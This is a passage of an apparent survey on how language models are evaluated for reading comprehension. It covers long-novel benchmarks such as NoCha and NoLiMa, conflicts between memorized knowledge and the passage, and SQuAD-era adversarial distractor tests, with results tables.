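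NoCha has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024, with an average length of almost 100,000 words. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Suppose that a model ignores the book and answers "true" with probability t each time. Its chance of getting a pair right is

P(pair correct) = t × (1 − t)

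This is largest when t is 1/2, which gives the 25% chance score. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right and none of the pairs. A model can also score below 25% if it gives the same answer to two claims because they are worded almost alike.

In the first results, from June 2024, GPT-4o got 55.8% of the pairs right, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. None of the five models with openly available weights beat random guessing. On single claims, readers of the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%), while GPT-4o was right 76.7% of the time. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would have gotten about 95% of pairs right, so people were far ahead on either measure.

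For 121 of the pairs, other readers judged how much of the book was needed. The table compares the pooled results of the commercial models with those of GPT-4o when it received only 50 excerpts, which made up 17% of the book on average. A search program chose the excerpts by the words they shared with the claim.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, excerpts |
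|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The search worked best on pairs that needed only a sentence or two of evidence, though there were only 15 of these. Across all the pairs that the main commercial models could attempt, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with excerpts, so most of its score did not depend on having the complete text.

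Surrounding text can also make a question harder. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about short stories, giving them either the relevant story or the entire collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the collection, so the other stories worked like distractors even though they weren't written to mislead. The Gemini models were relatively unaffected.

A model can label a claim correctly even when it has misread the book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a false claim about a man named Owen, explaining that he was not trying to solve a mystery. He was trying to solve one, and the claim was false because it misstated whose cousin he is. Three of the researchers checked explanations for correct labels on books they had read and found errors in 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's. They checked claims individually, so scoring by pairs would have caught some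 of these cases but not necessarily all.

### NoLiMa and the missing word match

The needle-in-a-haystack test is an older test of long texts. The experimenter plants a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 40.2% on NoCha but had a perfect score on this test at a similar length. The test's questions usually repeat words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by lexical overlap, the same cue that made many SQuAD questions easy.

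Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) remove that cue in *NoLiMa*. In one of their needles, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Connecting the two requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. The benchmark has 58 combinations of question and needle, with the needle placed at up to 26 positions in haystacks of different lengths.

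Overlap thus becomes something the experimenter controls. The needles and questions stay the same while the haystack grows, so a model's score on short texts shows whether it can make the connection at all, and any further loss comes from the length. Modarressi and colleagues use this short-text score as the baseline and report no human score. Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* page lists these results, in percent:

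| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4 | 64.7 | 41.0 | 16.4 |

In the original experiments, 10 of 12 models scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, which is less able to pick out the relevant sentence from a long text when that sentence shares no words with the question.

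The latest results, from July 2025, include models that write out their reasoning before answering. On the ten hardest combinations, OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% on short texts to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. Prompting Llama 3.3 to reason step by step raised its score from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000. This is likely partly because reasoning about Dresden helps only after the model has found the sentence about the opera house.

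Every NoLiMa question can still be answered from one planted sentence, the "needle", and the surrounding text is shuffled, so there is no story to follow. NoLiMa tests whether a model can look something up without matching words, so a perfect score would not show that the model can understand a novel. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to a million characters and requires models to cite the needle as evidence, which helps to distinguish finding the needle from guessing a name. In some versions, a second planted sentence agrees or conflicts with real-world facts.

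### Tests from late 2024 onward

*LongBench v2*, by Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, four points higher than people who had only 15 minutes per question. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) lists a median length of 25,000 words for the benchmark's dialogue histories and 167,000 for its collections of computer code, so most of these people must have searched the texts rather than read them in full. Their test was closer to QuALITY's 40-second condition than to its untimed one.

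*PRELUDE*, by Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), is a more direct test of comprehension. The system reads a story about a character's earlier life and decides whether it is consistent with the original book. The book doesn't contain that story, so the system usually has to gather indirect evidence. Models often gave the right answer for faulty reasons, and their reasoning was correct over 30% less often than people's. Karpinska and colleagues had found the same problem in explanations a year earlier, so it persisted in newer models.

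*Oolong* (2025) tests aggregation, in which the answer depends on combining information from many parts of the text. It has one synthetic part and one based on real text. The table gives scores at the shortest and longest lengths tested.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 128,000 | Real, 55,000 | Real, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
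| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored highest of the four models on both parts. On the synthetic part, it and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less than 3 points apart at 8,000 tokens and 37 points apart at 128,000, so the newer model's advantage was almost entirely on long texts. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. The scores show that models still had difficulty with long texts at the end of that year, long after they had stopped having trouble finding a planted sentence that shared words with the question.

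Some newer tests are too small to rank good models reliably. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes Fiction.liveBench as 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. The questions require inferring what characters know and when events happen, but each question is worth almost 3 percentage points.

### Does a question really need the whole text?

A famous book may already be in a model's training data, which can make even a question that depends on every chapter easy. Changing the names does not reliably prevent this. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from ∞Bench, a long-text benchmark that replaces the names in well-known novels, the model recognized the originals and identified the changes. Recent books are safer, but only temporarily, because a novel from 2023 could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.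 Most of NoCha's data is therefore private, and its website lists 164 pairs from 13 more books added in November 2024.

Another objection is that searching is a good way to use a long document. Anyone who wants to know the notice period in a contract should look for that clause rather than read every page. Lookup is a shortcut only when the question was meant to test wider reading. Search can also fail in practice, as NoCha shows. A program that selects excerpts by the words they share with the claim will miss the line that identifies Juliet as a writer if nothing in the claim points to her.

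Researchers cannot easily prove that a question needs the whole text. One short excerpt containing the answer disproves it, but proving it requires ruling out every short excerpt and every small combination of them. A novel of 6,000 sentences has about 18 million pairs of sentences. When a search program fails, it rules out only the excerpts it chose, just as a failed partial-input baseline rules out only one shortcut. Researchers usually rely on human ratings instead, but QuALITY's raters often disagreed, and NoCha's ratings cover only 8 of its 67 books.

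The amount of reading can depend on the answer. The claim that no writer joined the excursion is false, so a reader needs to find only one writer who did. If it were true, the reader would have to check everyone who went. Similarly, in PRELUDE, one contradictory sentence in a book can be enough to reject a prequel, while accepting it means finding no contradiction anywhere in the book.

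## Answers from memory instead of the passage

A model whose training data included a novel may be able to answer questions about it from memorized knowledge, meaning facts it learned in training and can state without the passage. The same problem affects short passages, because SQuAD, HotpotQA and many other benchmarks took theirs from Wikipedia, a common source of training data. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model used the passage or memorized knowledge.

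Researchers can test for answers from memory by withholding the passage. This shows how many questions a model could answer from memory, but not whether it relies on memory when the passage is there. They can also change the passage so that it contradicts what the model has memorized, and see which answer the model gives.

### Questions without their passages

In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested four OLMo models, whose training data is public, on questions from several datasets without showing them the passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

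| Dataset | OLMo 7B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 2.1 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| HotpotQA | 2.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 36.4 | 48.7 | 61.4 | 45.9 |

These models could answer very few SQuAD 1.1 questions from memory. Many of the questions make little sense without the passage. For example, nobody can say how many turnovers a quarterback had without knowing which game it was. The models also had instructions to reply "unanswerable" if a question had no answer, so they may have declined some that they could have answered. Larger models have probably memorized more.

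The scores above 50% on SQuAD 2.0 are mostly due to this option to decline, since a model that always declines gets about half of that dataset right. The answerable questions come from SQuAD 1.1, where the same models scored at most 5.8%.

The BoolQ scores, which range from 36% to 61%, don't show how many of the answers the models knew. Random guessing between yes and no gets about half of the questions right, and a model that sometimes declines to answer can score lower than that.

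In *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, Ye, Ou and colleagues (2023) inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the words in the text until ChatGPT changed its answer. On some items, ChatGPT still answered correctly after they had corrupted the whole passage. They took this as a sign that it had memorized the datasets, and proposed measuring memorization by the average share of corrupted words at which the answer changes.

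That measure also counts answers that come from guessing or general knowledge. Ye and colleagues converted every item to multiple choice, so an answer could stay the same by luck after the passage was corrupted. In one item, the question is whether Antarctica is a good place for Groundhog Day, and the facts provided are about groundhogs and the Antarctic climate. Most people could answer it without those facts and without having seen the dataset. Ye and colleagues also don't report how many items ChatGPT answered from a fully corrupted passage.

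### Swapping the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the standard way to make a passage contradict a model's memory. In their main example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the question is whom the United States fought in World War I. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answered "Germany".

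Their program takes a question q, an answer a and a passage c, and replaces every mention of a in the passage with a new answer a′. The result is (q, a′, c′), where c′ is the altered passage. Unlike Jia and Liang's distractors, the substitution changes the correct answer, so the model should answer a′.

The program works only on answers that are people, dates, numbers, organizations or places. Longpre and colleagues illustrate four kinds of substitution with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is Saint Peter.

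| Substitution | New answer comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter |
| Corpus | Answers of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap | Answers of a different type in the dataset | the United Nations |
| Popularity | Entities of the same type with a chosen level of fame | John Wayne |

Replacing the answer with an alias creates no conflict with the model's memory, so it tests whether a harmless change of wording changes the model's answer. A type swap usually produces nonsense. Most of the experiments use corpus substitution. People who read a sample of these passages marked the expected answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original passages, so some of the models' apparent failures may come from faulty examples.

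Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If pₒ is the share of questions on which it then gives the original answer, and pₛ the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. After the substitution, it gives the old answer to 20, the new answer to 50 and some other answer to 30. The ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or 0.29. The 30 other answers don't count, so a model can have a low ratio and still fail often. For example, models that select a span from the passage had a ratio close to zero, because the old answer was no longer there to select, but they gave some third answer at least 15% of the time.

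*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean that the model had no memorized answer to give. Answering correctly with the original passage doesn't prove that the model knew the fact beforehand. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) checked whether models knew each fact by asking for it without a contradicting statement. Some small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one, but they couldn't name the real author without the false statement either.

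### Model size, search quality and training

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a generative model that they fine-tuned on Natural Questions. When they increased its size from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50%, both on training questions and on new questions whose answers appear in the training set. A larger model can store more answers that could conflict with the passage.

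The passages used in training also affected the ratio. A search program supplied them, and some didn't contain the answer. Training still rewarded the model for giving the answer, which the model could do only from memory. Using lower-ranked search results, which contain the answer less often, raised the ratio. Training on passages that always contained the answer brought it close to zero. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a model trained with many passages per question. That model's ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, but higher when the search found the answer less reliably.

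As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added passages with corpus substitutions to the training data, increasing its size by about a quarter. The table shows exact match on the unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Exact match, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, new questions with answers seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
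| Natural Questions, new questions with new answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

Much of this memory seems to have come from fine-tuning, because before the extra training the model gave the old answer far more often if that answer had been in its training questions (ratios of 27.1% and 1.5%). It had partly memorized the dataset, much as BiDAF had learned AddSent's usual fake answers.

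The lower ratios show only that the model had learned to handle substitutions like those in its training. The gains of 7.1 and 4.4 points in exact match are better evidence that it had learned to use passages, because those tests had unaltered passages and unfamiliar answers. The lower score on the training set fits this explanation, since memorized answers are most useful there.

### The Zogloxians

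Passages that contradict what a model learned in training are an imperfect test of reading, because a model that answers wrongly may have understood the passage and disregarded it. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, therefore used invented facts that the model's training could neither supply nor contradict. Hermann and colleagues had replaced names with markers for much the same reason.

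They started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory and wrote three one-sentence passages for each:

- **Supported:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
- **Contradicting:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- **Imaginary:** The Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

All the models did almost perfectly on the supported and imaginary passages. On the contradicting ones, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 F1, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. With the other prompt, GPT-4 was nearly unaffected, as were Llama 2 and Mixtral. In 93% of the errors the model declined to answer, and in the other 7% it gave the real-world fact from memory, such as "the Euro" when the passage said that Germany's currency was now the Deutsche Mark. A memorization ratio would not count the declined answers.

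Basmov and colleagues then changed the sentences so that they no longer stated a fact, for example by writing that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights, might have, or would have if their society had been progressive. The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. Most models handled "did not" well, but all of them did much worse with "might have" and with conditionals. When ChatGPT failed, it nearly always answered as if the sentence were a plain statement. Memory can't explain this, because the Zogloxians don't exist. Some of the errors are debatable, though, since a person told that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights could reasonably reply "women's rights, perhaps".

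Memory did affect the answers when the hypothetical sentences were about real people and things. Models declined to answer less often if the sentence matched a fact they had memorized, and most declined more often if it contradicted one. Declining was correct in both cases, so the contradictions raised most models' scores. Basmov and colleagues call these models "right for the wrong reasons" because they declined in response to the contradiction rather than the word "might" or "if". Telling the models to ignore memorized facts improved the scores but did not remove the pattern.

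### When models follow the passage too readily

Longpre and colleagues' swaps can leave clues to the old answer. The passage about Taiwan still gives the date on which the United States declared war on Germany. In *ReEval*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT invent the new answers and rewrite the passages to fit. People judged the rewritten passages readable and found that they supported the new answers. The models were then tested on questions they had each answered correctly from the original passage. ChatGPT got 77.3% right and GPT-4 84.7%, as scored by a program that checks whether two answers mean the same thing.

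Some newer models follow a false statement almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered without the false sentence and then saw it presented as a new source, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In that version, models were more likely to keep their answers about well-known subjects.

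Whether a model answers from memory or from the passage also depends on the prompt, so these results don't show a general shift from one to the other. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts containing a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, but the wording of the question could matter more than size. Rewording it changed Qwen3-14B's share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the prompt. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate with another.

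Instructing a model to answer from the passage doesn't fully stop it from answering from memory either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established each model's answer from memory, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

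When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its belief. When told to use only its own knowledge, it often followed the passage instead. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. The 33.7% doesn't mean that its answers were usually false, because Sun and colleagues took the plausible passages from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers.

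Memory can also affect scoring. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage says people can treat a toothache at home and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. A model answered from the passage, and its reply agreed with the reference answer, "Yes". GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human judge less often than two people agreed with each other.

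### Passages that have changed since training

A model that can't answer a question without the passage may still benefit from memory, because it may find familiar text easier to use. Wu and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia's edit histories. They took earlier or later versions of the benchmark passages that should still contain the answer, and measured how similar in meaning each version was to the article in the model's training data. They removed every question the model had answered correctly without a passage.

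Across eight models and six datasets, accuracy generally fell as edits made the passages less similar to the training text. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 71.1% on BoolQ with the most similar passages and 12.5% with the least similar. The decline was much smaller on HotpotQA. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, which suggests that the edits had not made the questions unanswerable.

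The 12.5% score is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, probably because of the filter. Questions that a model answered correctly without the passage were removed, leaving only those it had answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answers would therefore score zero. The low score suggests that unfamiliar passages often failed to change the model's answer, but the filter accounts for part of the drop.

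Similarity to the training text is also hard to separate from similarity to the original benchmark passage. Crowdworkers wrote each SQuAD question for one version of a paragraph, and heavy editing may remove words that the paragraph shares with the question. A model that relies on lexical overlap would do worse on the edited paragraph even if it had never seen the original. Wu and colleagues found steeper declines on SQuAD 2.0 than on HotpotQA and suggest that datasets with more surface cues are more sensitive to editing, which fits the lexical overlap explanation too.

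### When memory is the right source

In a reading comprehension test, answering from memory is a shortcut even when the answer is correct, because it fails when the passage differs from what the model remembers. It also causes errors in practice when a user supplies a private document or newer information. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained when Argentina were the football world champions. If the prompt reports that Spain beat them in the 2026 final, the model should use the report.

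Models may be especially unlikely to follow the passage on facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was changeable or disputed was the most consistent predictor of a model failing to follow the passage, more consistent than the fact's popularity. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and a fact's edit history did not, but his questions were mostly about things that rarely change, such as who directed a film.

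At other times a user wants the model to resist the text. If a passage recommends motor oil for a toothache, the user needs to hear that this is a bad idea, and a search may return a page that an attacker has planted. Longpre and colleagues' type swaps, which replaced a date or number with a name, are a mild case. T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage. The rates of 98% and 99% in Jeripity Venkata's experiment are not clearly good or bad, because his prompts didn't say whether to believe the false sentence and many users would have wanted a correction.

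The most useful reply often gives both answers and says where they conflict. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do this by supplying two passages, one that agreed with the model's belief and one that plausibly contradicted it. A model received full credit only if it reported both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7, slightly below the much smaller OLMo2-13B at 60.9.

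## Large language models on the SQuAD-era adversarial tests

Jia and Liang's distractors halved the scores of 2017 models. Few researchers have run these tests on large language models, and those who have seldom used the same distractors or scoring. Comparisons within a single study suggest that large language models resist misleading sentences better than most encoder models do, but nobody has shown how well the newest ones do.

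### AddSent and its variants, by generation

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, compared three GPT models with seven encoder models. They used TextFlint, a toolkit that automatically alters test examples, to add AddSentDiverse distractors to the passages of 9,292 SQuAD questions. The table compares some of their F1 scores with earlier ones.

| Model | Distractors | Ordinary SQuAD | With distractor | Study |
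|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (recurrent) | AddSent | 75.5 | 34.3 | Jia and Liang |
| BERT (encoder) | Similar to AddOneSent | 88.4 | 63.8 | Tran and colleagues |
| BERT (encoder) | AddSentDiverse | 87.1 | 32.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| DeBERTa (encoder) | AddSentDiverse | 93.7 | 46.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Best fine-tuned model of up to 13 billion parameters | AddSent | 93.8 | 84.1 | Gupta and colleagues |
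| GPT-3.5, three examples in the prompt | AddSentDiverse | 89.6 | 68.0 | Chen and colleagues |

Two studies added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages, and BERT lost 25 points in one and 55 in the other. Differences between studies may therefore be due more to the distractors than to the models.

In Chen and colleagues' study, distractors lowered GPT-3.5's score by 22 points and the encoder models' scores by 38 to 58. GPT-3.5 had no such advantage when questions were machine-translated into another language and back. It lost 7.5 points, compared with 7.7 for BERT and 7.3 for DeBERTa. Successive GPT versions did not become more resistant to distractors. An older GPT-3 model, given three examples in the prompt, scored 85.4 on ordinary SQuAD and lost 20 points with distractors.

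Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) plots the scores of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on Jia and Liang's data, and on questions from Dynabench, against their scores on ordinary SQuAD. It also tests paraphrase detection on sentence pairs that share many words but may differ in meaning. The report concludes that the models no longer have difficulty with such pairs, a substantial step beyond the previous generation, but it draws this conclusion only for paraphrase detection.

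Bartolo and colleagues still provide the clearest comparison between AdversarialQA and ordinary SQuAD. In their tests, RoBERTa scored at best 86.9 on SQuAD and 52.7 on the questions written to defeat it. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report one of the highest recent AddSent scores, also for an encoder model. Using a training method that concentrates on names, ELECTRA reached an exact match of 89.9 on AddSent and 90.7 on ordinary SQuAD. The model had trained on AddSent distractors, and perhaps on some of the test questions, so the similar scores don't show that it would resist new distractors.

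No one appears to have published an AddSent, AddOneSent or AdversarialQA score for a frontier model released in 2026. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) offers a likely reason. Deveci and Ataman collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in official reports up to August 2025. The companies adopted no new reading comprehension benchmark after 2023, and they tended to drop a benchmark once their models did well on it. Adversarial versions of SQuAD have probably lost attention along with SQuAD itself, even though a high score on SQuAD doesn't guarantee a high score on them.

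### Why old and new scores are hard to compare

F1 was designed for models that return a span from the passage, and it penalizes a language model for replying in a full sentence. Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the model replies, "The Denver Broncos represented the AFC in Super Bowl 50." Without the articles, the reply has eight words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/8 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.4 even though the answer is correct.

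Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on ordinary SQuAD and measured an F1 of 66.8 and an exact match of 42.8 with no examples in the prompt. A single example raised these to 88.2 and 74.5. One example is very unlikely to have improved the model's reading ability, so most of the gain probably came from showing it how long an answer should be. Answer format also distorts the measured effect of distractors, which lowered GPT-3.5's score by 11 points without examples and by 22 with three. The model looks more robust without examples because it had fewer points to lose.

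Inclusion match avoids this problem by giving full credit to any response that contains a reference answer. The sentence about the Broncos would pass, but so would "either the Denver Broncos or the Carolina Panthers", so a model could pass a distractor test by mentioning both the right answer and the misleading one. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, checked 468 responses by hand and found that 99.8% of those marked correct were correct, and that about 5% of those marked wrong were also correct. Hedged answers were therefore rare in their sample. Inclusion match scores still aren't directly comparable to F1 scores, because the two use different scales.

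Memorization also complicates the results, because AddSent reuses questions and answers from SQuAD's development set, which has been public since 2016. A model that has memorized an answer can give it despite the distractor. The small OLMo models answered very few SQuAD questions correctly without the passages, but researchers would need to repeat that check for larger models.

Some reference answers are also wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues found an answer in the passage for 7 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions. Wu and colleagues found that people often couldn't give the reference answer to BoolQ questions even with the original passage. The answer to one question, "do you need a visa to visit oman", depends on who is asking.

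When researchers keep only the questions that models fail, a larger share of the remaining questions have wrong reference answers. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and a model fails all 30 and a tenth of the other 970, it fails 127 questions in total. The 30 make up 24% of those failures, so a perfect reader would score only 76% on the 127 questions.

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MRCEval*, used this kind of filter on SQuAD. They turned its questions into multiple choice, with wrong options written by GPT-4o, and kept 132 that at least one of three small language models had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 got 90.9% of these right, o3-mini 87.9% and GPT-3.5 67.4%. Since the two best models missed only 12 questions each, few of the reference answers can be wrong, but faulty questions could account for many of those 12. The scores also show that questions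 a small model gets wrong can be easy for a larger one. GPT-4o and o3-mini differ by only four questions, too few to rank them.

### Misleading sentences among sixteen alterations

Wu and colleagues also tested encoder models and language models on sixteen artificial changes to SQuAD passages, such as misspelling words, deleting them or paraphrasing the whole passage. Their version of AddSent puts the distractor at the start of the passage. The table gives relative changes on SQuAD 1.1, so a fall from 80 to 72 would appear as −10%.

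| Model | Score used | Misleading sentence added | Words split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | F1 | −26.1% | −14.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | F1 | −11.5% | −7.2% |
| Falcon-40B | Inclusion match | −14.7% | −0.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Inclusion match | −10.8% | −0.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Inclusion match | −9.2% | +0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Inclusion match | −5.3% | −1.5% |

Adding the misleading sentence hurt each language model in the table more than any of the other fifteen changes did, while splitting words at random hardly affected them. The models were much less sensitive to garbled text than BERT, but they still had the weakness that Jia and Liang found. DeBERTa's loss was similar to those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, so as far as the two scores can be compared, a language model was not always more resistant than a good encoder model.

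It is unclear how many of these failures were misreadings. From the SQuAD 2.0 version of the test, Wu and colleagues sampled 50 questions that GPT-3.5 had failed after a distractor was added. People gave the reference answer to only 28% of them, the lowest figure for any of the sixteen changes. Some distractors may have changed the correct answer, some references may have been wrong, and some questions may have been hard from the start. All three problems are more common in a sample of questions that GPT-3.5 had failed. In Jia and Liang's own test, where crowdworkers had screened the distractor sentences, human F1 was 79.5.

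### Passages changed by Wikipedia editors

Added distractors can sound artificial. The main experiment by Wu and colleagues instead replaced benchmark passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. A program searched for pairs of neighboring revisions in which one version of a paragraph matched the benchmark passage. It kept a pair if the changed paragraph still contained all the reference answers to at least one question. The questions and reference answers stayed the same.

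One edit closely resembled an AddSent distractor. A SQuAD passage lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, and the question asks which of them was a Goldman Sachs CEO, with Jon Corzine as the correct answer. The edited passage adds Jon Winkelreid, "CEO of TPG Group and former COO of Goldman Sachs", to the list. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B answered correctly from the original passage but switched to Winkelreid after the edit. All the important words of the question appear near his name, but he was CEO of a different company.

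Most edits did no harm. Sixteen encoder models trained on SQuAD lost at most 1% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1. Their largest loss on SQuAD 2.0 was 3.06%, measured on only the answerable questions. The location of an edit predicted which questions a model would fail, but its kind and size did not. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 71.5% of the questions that every encoder model still got right, compared with 34.5% of those that at least one model now got wrong.

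To test large language models, Wu and colleagues collected questions that at least one encoder model had failed after the passage was edited. The encoder had to score an exact match on the original passage and an F1 below 0.4 on the edited one, or make the equivalent mistake on an unanswerable question. This gave 234 questions in SQuAD 1.1 format and 442 in SQuAD 2.0 format. The table shows scores before and after the edits, using F1 for DeBERTa and inclusion match for the other models.

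| Model | SQuAD 1.1 questions | Relative change | SQuAD 2.0 questions | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 | −7.8% | 80.1 → 75.1 | −6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0 → 83.3 | −8.5% | 51.6 → 47.1 | −8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 → 81.6 | −11.6% | 80.5 → 74.2 | −7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 → 81.2 | −7.8% | 76.0 → 66.7 | −12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6 → 68.4 | −13.0% | 61.3 → 54.1 | −11.8% |
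| Falcon-40B | 69.7 → 62.8 | −9.8% | 38.7 → 36.9 | −4.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.4 → 50.0 | −6.4% | 32.8 → 23.5 | −28.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 78.5 | −15.2% | 86.7 → 73.0 | −15.8% |

Selecting the questions made the measured loss much larger: DeBERTa lost 0.5% on the full set of edited SQuAD 1.1 passages and 15.2% on the selected questions. By design, the selected set excludes edits that only helped or made no difference. Wu and colleagues also chose which of two revisions to treat as the original by checking which order caused more encoder failures, so the "edited" passage can be the older one. The language-model losses therefore don't show how often an ordinary edit would cause a mistake.

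They do show that edits which mislead encoder models also tend to mislead language models, since no language model was used to select the edits. GPT-4o's score on the SQuAD 1.1 questions fell by the equivalent of 17 questions out of 234. The tests on four other datasets are a better guide to the effect of edits that nobody had selected for difficulty. The language models lost between 0.1% and 2.4% on HotpotQA and between 3% and 5% on BoolQ. On DROP and on TyDi QA, whose questions were written by people who wanted to know the answer, results ranged from losses of almost 10% to small gains.

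The headline relative loss of 28.28% comes from Falcon-7B and is mostly a result of its low starting score. Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each got 41 fewer of the SQuAD 2.0 questions right, a loss of 9.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B started at 76.0, so its relative loss was 12.2%.

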